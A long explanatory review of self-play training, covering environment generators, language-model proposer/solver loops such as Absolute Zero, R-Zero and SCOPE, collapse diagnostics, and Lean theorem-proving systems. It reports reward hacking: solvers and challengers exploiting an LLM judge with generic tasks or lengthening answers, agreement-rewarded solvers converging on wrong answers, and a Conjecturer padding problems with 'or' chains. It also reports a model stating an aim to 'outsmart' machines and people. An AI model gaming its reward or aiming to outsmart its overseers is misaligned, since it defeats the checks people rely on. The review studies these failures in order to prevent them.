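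In OMNI the language model selects tasks, while in its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), language models also write the environments as code. This lets them add new kinds of objects and rules, which POET's mutations could not. Showing that a learner has gained anything would take a test like XLand's, on tasks that the generator did not write, because a growing collection of programs does not show this by itself.

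DeepMind's Genie models replace the program with a neural network trained on video, which generates each new image in response to the player's last action. This could supply worlds that look far more varied than XLand's, but the network is not guaranteed to follow consistent rules. Hide-and-seek agents exploited errors even in a simulator written by hand, and a learner could find many more in a generated world. AgentGarten avoided part of this problem by keeping a conventional simulator underneath its generated images.

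### A limited vocabulary of worlds

Sceptics can object that all these generators only recombine a fixed set of elements. The 2019 POET paper concedes that the system could eventually "max out" the difficulty of its terrains, and the 2020 Enhanced POET paper concedes that even the improved version would probably run out of terrains that its walker could physically cross. XLand has an astronomical number of games, but they all consist of being near or on, seeing, or holding a few coloured shapes, so no sequence of them would teach an agent to read.

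Wang and colleagues reply that the domain imposes the limit, and that the algorithm could continue for as long as there was something left to discover. This is a fair defence of POET, but someone still has to supply a richer domain. The "problem problem" that Leibo and colleagues described would then remain, with people building new generators instead of new tasks.

Writing environments as code is a stronger reply, because a general programming language can describe any world a computer can simulate. The limit then comes from what the language model tends to write. It might keep returning to familiar worlds, as the model in Digital Red Queen may have kept returning to familiar warriors.

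A more practical reply is that a generator need not be unlimited if the learner will run out of capacity or computation first. XLand's agents played fewer than one in 10^31 of its possible two-player games. But most of those games differ only in details such as the colour of a sphere, so this fraction is a poor measure of how many different skills remained to be learned. XLand's 42 hand-written tasks are a better check, though they too were limited to its objects and relations, so they could not test whether agents were still gaining skills that mattered outside XLand.

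## Language models that set their own problems

POET and XLand built their tasks from a fixed set of obstacles, shapes and relations. A language model can write a problem about anything people can put into words, so it might keep giving itself harder ones. Since 2025, researchers have tested this with two roles. A proposer writes problems, and a solver tries to answer them. A verifier, such as a program that runs code, decides which answers are right. Reinforcement learning trains both roles on the results, and the next round begins with a stronger solver.

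One model can play both proposer and solver under different instructions, or each role can have its own copy of the model. The solver earns reward for right answers, but the proposer's reward is not simply the negative of the solver's. If it were, the proposer could score best by writing unsolvable problems, much as a maze designer rewarded only for defeating its agents can wall off the goal.

### What the proposer earns

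A solver learns most from problems it sometimes gets right. The usual training method has it attempt each problem several times, then reinforces the attempts that scored above their average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none scores above the average, so the solver learns nothing from that problem.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore give the proposer a reward of

1 − 2|p − 1/2|,

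where p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. If the solver succeeds in 4 of 8 attempts, p is 0.5 and the reward is 1. If it succeeds in 7 of 8, p is 0.875, which is 0.375 away from one half, and the reward is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a different rule. Their proposer earns 1 − p, except that it earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails.

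| Successful attempts | R-Zero's reward | Absolute Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero thus rewards the proposer most for problems that the solver can barely solve. This is reasonable only if successes are certain to be real, because the proposer gets almost the maximum reward for a problem whose only success was lucky or misjudged. Absolute Zero checks answers by running code. R-Zero has no answer key, so it counts an attempt as a success if its answer matches the solver's most common one.

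### Absolute Zero

The tasks in Absolute Zero are short Python programs, each with an input and the output it produces. The solver has to work out one of these from the others:

- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input that would produce it.
- Given a short description and half of a set of example inputs and outputs, it writes a program, which must also work on the other half.

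One model both proposes the problems and solves them. When it proposes a program and an input, Python runs them to get the output, so the answer key doesn't depend on the model's own prediction. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. Training began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and the model wrote the rest. Later prompts included a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

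Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, all human-written. The scores below are percentages, with coding and mathematics weighted equally. Qwen models come from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta. "3B" means three billion adjustable weights.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
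| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Absolute Zero raised the 7B Coder model's mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on programs. Its overall score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. But that model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, not the Coder version. When Absolute Zero also started from the ordinary version, it scored 46.8 overall, 1.8 points lower than the comparable model. These results show that self-made tasks can compete with human-selected ones, but not that they are better.

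On tasks like those used in training, the 3B model seemed to level off, while the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps. The Llama model gained less from problems it set itself than from human-selected ones, which raised its score by 4.5 points. It also occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart" machines and people. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that such training still needs human oversight.

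Training the proposer made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver's role, the ordinary 7B model still reached 45.4, keeping 80% of the full gain. The proposer still changed along with the solver because both roles share the same weights, so this did not test a fixed source of tasks. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's instructions lowered the score more, to 43.8.

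### R-Zero and its decline

R-Zero sets only mathematics problems and uses no program to check the answers. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger trains first, against a frozen Solver that attempts each question ten times. The Challenger loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree. The system treats the most common answer to each question as correct and trains the Solver to give it.

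After three rounds, Huang and colleagues reported these average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | With an untrained Challenger | With a trained Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

In the text of their paper, Huang and colleagues report gains of 6.5 and 5.5 points for the two Qwen models, slightly different from those in the table. Scores on general reasoning benchmarks also rose. The 4B model's average on these went from 26.3 to 31.2, but only to 26.7 when they stopped filtering questions by how well the answers agreed. Agreement is a rough check on a question's quality as well as its difficulty, since answers to a badly posed question tend to disagree.

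An untrained Challenger is closer to a fixed source of tasks than anything in the Absolute Zero experiments. It produced about a third of the gain from a trained Challenger for the 4B model and two-thirds for the 8B model. Training the Challenger therefore helped, but how much varied widely. The comparison doesn't show which Solver would have stopped improving first.

Longer runs made every model worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round, while the model with 4 billion improved for three rounds and then declined sharply.

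### Games, software and essays

SPIRAL, also from 2025, has language models play zero-sum games, which is much closer to self-play in Go or poker. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other methods on Qwen3-4B. SPIRAL averaged 47.0 on the seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.6 for the untrained model, 46.4 for Absolute Zero and 49.1 for R-Zero. Playing games can therefore improve mathematics scores about as much as working on self-made programs. With SPIRAL, the model's score rose from 68.2 to 76.4 on the MATH benchmark but fell from 41.0 to 38.4 on Olympiad problems. These scores don't show whether the opponents had to keep learning. Self-play SWE-RL, from December 2025, applied self-play to software repair, where a project's tests can check whether a fix works.

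Essays and plans have no such test. *Self-Play via Co-Evolving Policies for Open-Ended Tasks* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOPE, a system that uses a judge instead. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it, such as a summary, a plan or a long answer. The Solver does not see the article and has to search for the information. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the article, writes a list of criteria and marks whether the Solver's response meets each one. The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver meets half the criteria on average.

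Three rounds of SCOPE training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on eight open-ended benchmarks from 24.4 to 34.8. Qwen3-8B reached 43.1 with SCOPE, compared with 41.5 when trained on about 9,000 prompts collected by other researchers. Scores for short factual answers also rose by up to 13.8 points. The method needs no human-written tasks, but it draws on a human-written encyclopedia.

When Kwan and colleagues froze the Challenger as a control, the Solver stopped improving after the first round, whereas it kept improving with a Challenger that was learning. This difference would be expected if adaptive opponents keep producing new capability, but three rounds are too few to show how long it lasts.

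Both roles also learned to exploit the judge. Without checks, the Challenger wrote generic tasks unrelated to the article. Without a length penalty, the Solver wrote longer and longer answers, because the judge tended to score them higher. Kwan and colleagues found that the judge had more trouble writing good criteria than applying them.

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine judging models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without criteria, about what guessing between two answers would give, and from 64% to 84% with them. Even the best judge was still wrong in about one case in six, and training rewards a solver for finding those cases. *J-Zero* (2026) goes further than SCOPE by letting the judge evolve along with the other two roles.

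### Which tasks enter training

Many researchers have tried to prevent collapse by adjusting the rewards. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that which tasks enter the training data matters more. They tested this on a task from Absolute Zero, predicting the output of a Python program, by changing three things separately.

The solver's reward was either grounded, with Python checking the answer, or based on agreement, with each answer earning a reward equal to the share of 16 attempts that matched it. The proposer earned more when the solver failed to give the right answer, which was either Python's output or the answer the proposer claimed. A gate admitted either only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or everything the system could read.

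They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language invented for the purpose, with 15 operators and whole-number outputs. A pretrained model could not have seen this language, and programs written in it never have ambiguous outputs. The untrained model's accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the invented language.

| Gate | Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Python accuracy | Invented language |
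|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Python or interpreter | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Python or interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Python or interpreter | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Python or interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

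In Python, every run with the gate learned, while those without it fell almost to zero. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, and within about 200 steps they earned nearly the full reward with almost no correct answers. Ambiguous tasks made this worse because they were the easiest to agree on, so bad data earned more reward than good data. Solvers with a grounded reward failed because the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depended on chance details, such as the order in which Python stores items, and no solver can learn to predict those.

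Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is enough without the gate. The exception is their invented language, where solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy without it. They explain that the language has no ambiguous programs, which serves the same purpose as the gate. The gate also relies on running the code, so these experiments show that an outside check can help as much when it filters the training data as when it is part of the reward, not that a loop can work without one.

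Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed into uniform wrong answers sooner when the proposer had an accurate answer key from Python. Pu and colleagues think this happens because such a proposer writes clean, well-structured tasks, which make it easier for all the attempts to agree.

A faulty filter can do damage that test scores don't show at first. In runs where both roles went unchecked, Pu and colleagues let through a set fraction of the programs that should have failed the filter. When they admitted 5% of these programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind did not collapse until they admitted 40%. An average over several kinds of test held up even longer, so someone watching only that average would have noticed the problem late.

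The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly finds, across 1,250 papers, that researchers have demonstrated greater self-improvement where the check on a model's work is stronger. It ranks formal verifiers as the strongest check and a model's opinion of its own work as the weakest.

### More data, but less to learn

A model can stop learning from the problems it sets itself even when those problems are valid. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue from experiments on a self-play coding task that self-play loops usually stall because they produce more data without more learnable information.

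They measure this by asking how well a model of limited size and computing time could compress the data. Let P* be the model within those limits that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the model's own description, and the second term is how much of the data X remains unpredictable to it. The length of P* is then the learnable information. A million zeros contain almost none, because a very short description covers them. A million random digits also contain almost none, because no description helps to predict them. Useful training data lies between these, with patterns that are complicated but within the learner's reach. The measure resembles the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues, which also rules out both repetition and noise.

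In most of these systems, the proposer, the solver and any judge draw on the same pretrained weights. Liu and colleagues recommend improving the proposer and verifier as the solver improves, giving the model more capacity or more time to think as the data becomes more complex, and feeding outside information, such as documents, into the loop.

Some other results support this account. Larger models lasted longer in R-Zero, as expected if capacity sets a limit. Yu and colleagues asked models to write 1,000 questions without examples and scored how many distinct kinds they produced, counting near-duplicates as one. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. When the questions drew on a pool of 175 human-written instructions, the score reached 29.1, higher than the pool's own score of 20.0. But questions on more varied topics do not necessarily contain more learnable information, and the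 experiment did not test this by training a solver on them.

### Different words, same problem

Li and colleagues found that, as training went on, the questions written by R-Zero's Challenger became more like those of earlier rounds and required increasingly similar reasoning, even though a falling repetition penalty suggested growing variety. The penalty compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits is worded differently from one about vehicles and wheels, but both may need the same pair of equations.

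This is a form of cycling, and R-Diverse's remedy resembles the hall of fame in coevolution. It keeps a memory of past questions and penalises the Challenger for repeating them. To compare questions by the reasoning they require, it has another language model translate each into a Python program with neutral variable names, and measures how similar the programs are. It also trains the Solver on some old questions so that it can still answer them.

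On the 4B model, R-Diverse averaged 50.7 in mathematics after three rounds and 52.6 after five, compared with R-Zero's 49.1 after three. On the 8B model, R-Diverse averaged 55.4 and 56.5, compared with R-Zero's 54.7. Memory and a better test of variety therefore postponed the decline by at least two rounds. But the gains over those two rounds were small, and the loop relies partly on extra outside models to translate and compare questions.

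### A warning before the decline

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B, using the MATH dataset. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers and measured its error in predicting the next round's text. If its average error per word fragment is 1.0 on the old text and 1.3 on the new, the new round has an information gain of 0.3. If the errors are equal, the new round contains nothing the small model had not already learned.

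The gain fell to zero at round 3. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4, levelled off, and began to decline at round 9. Four more common warning signs, including the randomness of the Solver's answers and the variety of its wording, rose and fell without indicating trouble. Wang and colleagues report the same general pattern in five other methods. They propose giving more weight to unfamiliar examples and stopping when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

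In theory, the measure equals the difference between the two rounds' distributions of text plus any increase in randomness, so a Challenger that began writing gibberish would appear to offer new information. A gain near zero is good evidence that a loop has stopped producing new information, but a high gain does not show that the solver has anything worthwhile to learn.

### Collapse on fixed tasks

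A model's performance can also collapse when it trains on problems it didn't write. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models on a fixed set of competitive-programming tasks and used a program to grade the answers. In one run, the 7B model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

That was a single run, but Lin found the same rise and fall in repeated shorter runs with 3B and 7B models. Each experiment chained ten stretches of 20 steps. With a simple learning rule, the 7B model finished with a success rate of 11.8%. A rule that compares attempts within a group, as R-Zero does, raised this to 20.7%, but the model still lost about 17 points between its peak and the end of each stretch. With the simple rule, stopping each stretch soon after the expected peak and continuing from the best version so far gave a success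 rate of 22.2%.

### Where the diagnoses disagree

Lin's results conflict with the strongest conclusion from *Survive or Collapse*. A fixed set of programming tasks graded by a program should be at least as safe as a gate with a grounded reward, yet Lin's training collapsed. The two projects used different tasks and training settings, so the gate may be sufficient only when the learning rule is stable enough. Lin's results also mean that a decline in self-play need not come from the proposer. A control with fixed tasks and the same number of training steps would help separate the proposer's effect from that of the learning rule.

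The other disagreements are smaller than they seem, because Pu and colleagues explain why loops lose ability, while Liu and colleagues mainly explain why they stop gaining it. Even the gated runs in *Survive or Collapse* reached a ceiling, which Pu and colleagues attribute to the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems. A good gate may therefore prevent collapse, but performance can still plateau.

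Wang and colleagues argue that fixing one role at a time is not enough, and they found that measures of variety did not predict the decline. Li and colleagues consider lost variety the main problem. However, Wang and colleagues' measures compared wording, which Li and colleagues say is misleading. Comparing the reasoning instead might have revealed the decline.

The practical advice still differs. Wang and colleagues would stop the loop when it stops producing gains, Li and colleagues would make the proposer search harder, and Liu and colleagues would bring in new information. If Liu and colleagues are right, R-Diverse should eventually stall too, however good its memory, but its five rounds are too few to tell.

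### Whether training only sharpens the base model

Sceptics object that such training only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do. Suppose a model solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts, and its wrong answers all differ. The most common answer is then right, and R-Zero's Solver learns to give it nearly every time. Its score on this problem rises from 60% to almost 100%, but choosing the original model's most common answer would also have given the right one. If 3 attempts are right and 5 agree on the same wrong answer, the same training makes the model worse.

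Several results fit this objection. Lin attributes the early rise to useful behaviour already present in the pretrained model, and 50 steps is very little training in which to learn programming. Lin also cites 2024 work by Wu and colleagues in which repeated self-training raised the success rate on first attempts but made answers less varied and worsened performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem. In Absolute Zero, stronger starting models gained more. Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the 7B model scored 46.7 on the same tests, almost exactly what Absolute Zero reached starting from the ordinary version. This suggests that the model's score before further training understated what it could do, although the instruction-tuned version had also learned from additional data.

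*Survive or Collapse* offers some evidence that self-play can produce new capability. It tested a model on an invented language, whose rules the model could not have memorised in pretraining, and accuracy rose from about 0.53 to between 0.60 and 0.63. But a model that starts at 0.53 can already do much of the task, so this modest rise could also come from sharpening existing abilities.

Liu and colleagues reply with a theoretical argument that rearranging what a model already knows creates no new information in the classical sense, but can still create something new to learn when computation is limited. It is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recover them from the product, so a proposer can write factoring problems that it knows the answers to but could not solve itself. A solver that found a method for them would have gained an ability, even though all the data came from the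 same weights. AlphaGo Zero is a practical example, since the rules of Go fit on a page and everything else it learned came from computation.

AlphaGo Zero also had the rules of Go to correct its judgements, but a vote among a model's own answers has no outside check. This suggests that R-Zero is the most likely of these systems to be mainly sharpening what its model can already do. Absolute Zero has a better chance of learning something new because running code in Python can show that its answers are wrong. SCOPE's articles can also give its Solver information that the pretrained model lacked.

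A direct test would give the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. If the original model eventually solved everything the trained one did, training would only have made correct answers more frequent. Most of the benchmark scores above come from a single attempt per problem, and the rest average over attempts, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations.

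## Theorem proving: how long self-play lasts with a proof checker

Many of the language models in the previous section learned from a verifier that could be wrong, such as a vote or a judging model. In formal mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof, so researchers can run self-play for a long time without rewarding wrong answers and see what else makes it stall.

### What Lean checks

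Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. For example, the proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. For longer proofs, the user applies tactics, which are small programs that simplify the remaining goals or split them into parts. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof.

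A proof checker removes the rewards for wrong answers that caused some of the collapses in language-model self-play. In Lean, a wrong proof earns no reward, even if many attempts agree on it. A time limit may cause Lean to reject a correct proof that takes too long to check, but never to accept a wrong one.

However, the kernel checks only the statement as written, which may not be what its author meant. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a prover on a public collection of research conjectures, and it found a short disproof of the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians have known to be true for about two decades. The Lean version was missing a hypothesis. The kernel also can't judge whether a theorem is worth proving, which matters once a model invents its own theorems.

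Theorem proving has no natural opponent. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2023) points out that a prover faces a set of statements to prove, with no obvious way to turn one that is too hard into easier ones. Researchers have therefore often used expert iteration, in which a model attempts many proofs, trains on the correct ones and tries again.

### STP

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) added a second role, the conjecturer, which invents statements for the prover. One language model plays both roles. The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma (a smaller result) used in that proof, and writes a related statement. For example, from 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it produced 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1.

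The prover makes 32 attempts at each new conjecture and at each unproved statement in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary mathematical text. The conjecturer then trains on the conjectures that the prover proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. Dong and Ma excluded the 20% of these with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement, since a long statement with a short proof is often needlessly complicated. They also weighted the rest to match the mix of topics among the unproved statements.

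An experiment with Isabelle, another proof assistant, shows why expert iteration stalls. After the model had proved 11.4% of the statements, it made 2.5 million attempts at the rest, and only 131 succeeded, which is too few proofs for training to change a model much. But the prover succeeded on at least 47% of the conjectures, which gave it far more to learn from.

In Lean, STP had proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook after 48 rounds and 241 million attempted proofs. The best previous result, from expert iteration, was 13.2%. Dong and Ma also gave the model more attempts without further training, and STP did better with the same number of attempts. The previous section proposed a similar test for whether training only sharpens what a model can already do. The result suggests that STP did more than that, although the model might eventually have found some of the same proofs without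 further training.

Part of the remaining gap came from the data. Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, for example because an assumption was missing. They estimated that even a perfect prover could prove only 38.7% to 68.5% of the collection.

*LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tended to concentrate on a few topics, even when the starting theorems were varied, and that training could become unstable as the data changed. Dong and Ma dealt with forgetting by periodically retraining the original model on all the correct proofs found so far.

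### AlphaProof and its fixed problem generator

DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a network with 3 billion weights that suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps a proof needs. A tree search uses these suggestions to explore possible proofs. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

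Every game of Go starts from an empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position that leads to every problem. So DeepMind used a language model to translate about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof to train on. Some translations changed the meaning of the original problem, but AlphaProof could still learn by trying to prove or disprove them. By the end of the main training, which took about 80,000 TPU-days, it had proved or disproved all but a small fraction of the statements.

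For harder problems, AlphaProof uses a language model to write many variants of the target problem, such as simplifications and generalisations, and trains on them while continuing to try the target. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), this model is a fixed Gemini model, so it doesn't learn which variants help.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved in two sets that AlphaProof had not trained on. One set contains past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry, and the other contains problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

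| Method | Average computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Even the shorter training budget used 100 times as much computation as the longer search, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the variants rather than the extra computation. But the last tenfold increase still added 10.6 points on the Putnam problems, so the gains from training on variants had not levelled off there.

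At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and their combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of gold.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues asked how many problems in a fixed set a model could solve if self-play ran much longer than in earlier work. They thought earlier systems stalled because the conjecturer learned to write artificially complicated problems, which earned reward without helping the solver. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, the Guide, which scores the quality of each invented problem.

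All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained extensively in Lean. This model gave scores in the right format only about half the time, so the researchers first trained the Guide on 2,048 examples written with GPT-4.1 mini. The Guide then stays fixed while the Solver and the Conjecturer learn separately.

The targets were 3,323 Lean problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. Bailey and colleagues had removed easy problems and, as far as they could, false ones. In each round:

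1. The Conjecturer reads each unsolved target and writes a simpler problem that should help with it.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at every target and every invented problem, and Lean checks them.
3. The Solver trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solved in no more than half its attempts.
4. The Conjecturer trains on a reward that combines difficulty and quality.

That reward is

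R = R_solve × R_guide.

If the Solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, R_solve is 1 − s. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in that round. The Guide rates a problem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and gives 1 for redundancy if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it doesn't. Then

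R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of zero. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

If the Solver proves an invented problem in 2 of 8 attempts, R_solve is 0.75. If the Guide also gives the problem 4 for relevance and 0 for both complexity and redundancy, R_guide is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A harder problem that the Solver proves in only 1 of 8 attempts has an R_solve of 0.875. But if it scores 2 for both relevance and complexity and has an unnecessary assumption, R_guide is only 2 and the reward is 1.75. The Conjecturer therefore gets a larger reward for the easier problem. Before training, the program rescales the rewards in each round to run from 0 to 1.

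### Results after 200 rounds

Bailey and colleagues compared SGS with the best of three reinforcement learning methods that trained only on the target problems. They counted a target as solved once any attempt had succeeded. SGS passed the other method's estimated long-run limit in fewer than 80 rounds. Its own estimated limit was 67.1%, which they report as 7% higher. They don't specify whether the 7% is in percentage points, which would put the other method's limit at about 60%, or relative, which would put it at about 63%.

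After about 200 rounds, SGS had also solved more targets than the 671-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. The comparison was unequal because the small model had by then made well over a thousand attempts at many of the problems and had trained on its successes.

The reinforcement learning baseline never solved 1,346 of the targets. SGS solved almost 10% of these and made steady progress on them from the start. However, it had 8 million attempts in total to the baseline's 4 million. The comparison also favours SGS because it covers only problems that one baseline run missed, and a second baseline run would probably have solved a few of them by luck.

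SGS did better than giving the original model more attempts, and it overtook STP on the same targets after about 1 million attempts. The Solver's success rate within a single round rose steadily, so the Solver was not forgetting old proofs as it found new ones. But Bailey and colleagues measured success on the targets and did not report whether the Solver improved on a separate set of problems.

### Four ways to stall

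Bailey and colleagues then removed or changed parts of SGS:

| Version | Conjecturer reads unsolved targets | Guide | Conjecturer learns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Estimated limit of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Yes | Estimated limit of 65.5% |
| Frozen Conjecturer | Yes | No | No | Better than the baseline, worse than No Guide |
| No targets | No | No | Yes | No better than the baseline |
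| Different learning rule for the Solver | Yes | Yes | Yes | No better than that rule without self-play |

Without the Guide, over 80% of the invented problems eventually had conclusions made of parts joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so the Conjecturer could probably make a provable problem difficult by putting one provable part among several others. The Solver had more solvable problems to train on than in full SGS, but it solved fewer targets. The proof checker could not prevent this because every proof was correct.

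In the **No targets** version, the Conjecturer only had to write interesting theorems. It produced many that were difficult but solvable, but they did not help solve more targets. This version also had no Guide, so the fair comparison is with the No Guide version, which clearly beat the baseline. Showing the Conjecturer what the Solver still couldn't solve therefore accounts for more of SGS's gain than the Guide does.

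In the **frozen Conjecturer** version, the Conjecturer doesn't learn, as with AlphaProof's problem generator. The Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the Conjecturer tended to write, so the supply of useful new ones shrank and training became increasingly like the baseline. This version differs from the No Guide version only in that its Conjecturer doesn't learn, so comparing the two is one of the most direct tests of the claim that adaptive challenges keep a learner improving. The No Guide version did better, even though its Conjecturer was drifting towards long chains of "or".

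With a learning rule called CISPO, the Solver soon wrote nearly the same proof on every attempt at a problem. For almost every problem, its attempts then either all succeeded or all failed. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO might still work with an added reward for variety.

These failures have different causes, but in each one the Solver stops getting problems that are both within its reach and useful for the targets. Bailey and colleagues found one sign that full SGS avoided this. For the last 300 targets it solved, the share of rounds in which the related problem was suitable for training rose in the lead-up to the solution. This fits the idea that the invented problems served as stepping stones, but the share might also have risen because the Solver was improving overall.

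### The fitted ceiling

The long-run limits come from fitting a curve to the share of targets solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the number of attempts so far, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the share the curve approaches as attempts increase indefinitely. At C_mid attempts, the model has made half of its eventual gain. B controls how quickly it makes the rest. If B were 1, the model would make 90% of its gain by 9 times C_mid and 99% by 99 times C_mid.

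Self-play raised the limit on how many targets could be solved but did not remove it. With A fitted at 67.1%, about a third of the targets would remain unsolved however long SGS ran, if the fitted curve is right. The curve does not show what sets this limit, just as the rating curves in Hex flattened both at perfect play and when the network was too small. Some targets may be unprovable, because the researchers relied on other models to find the false ones. The 7B model may also be too small, or the fixed Guide may fail to recognise the more advanced stepping stones that the hardest targets require. Bailey and colleagues expect that the Guide would eventually have to learn too.

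The ceiling is also an extrapolation. The baseline solved 1,977 targets, and SGS solved at most about 134 of the others, so SGS can't have solved more than about 63.5% of the total by the end. Repeatedly fitting the curve to a random half of the data gave estimates of A with a standard deviation of 1.1%. Leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered the estimate by 1.6%. The fitted ceilings for SGS with and without the Guide also differ by 1.6 points, so they are weak evidence on their own that the Guide helps. SGS's lead over the version without the Guide throughout training is better evidence. None of these checks measures how much the result would change if the whole run were repeated.

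The formula also assumes that progress levels off. This is reasonable for a fixed set of targets, since the solve rate can't exceed 100%. But it means the experiment can't show whether self-play would keep finding new theorems if the targets kept changing.

### When the number of theorems could keep growing

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) models theorems as points in a network, with two theorems linked if every prover of a given kind would succeed on them about equally often. A conjecturer moves along the links from known theorems to neighbouring ones, and the prover trains on what the conjecturer finds. Chen and Li prove that, under some assumptions about how well the prover learns, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds if the network is infinite and well enough connected.

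Theorems are well connected if at least a fixed share of the links from any finite group of them lead outside the group. In an endlessly branching tree where every theorem has three links, a connected group of n theorems has n + 2 links leading out. The group has 3n links in total, counting links between members twice, so more than a third always lead out. In a single endless chain, only two links lead out of a connected group, however many theorems the prover knows. The proof does not establish which of these structures real mathematics resembles.

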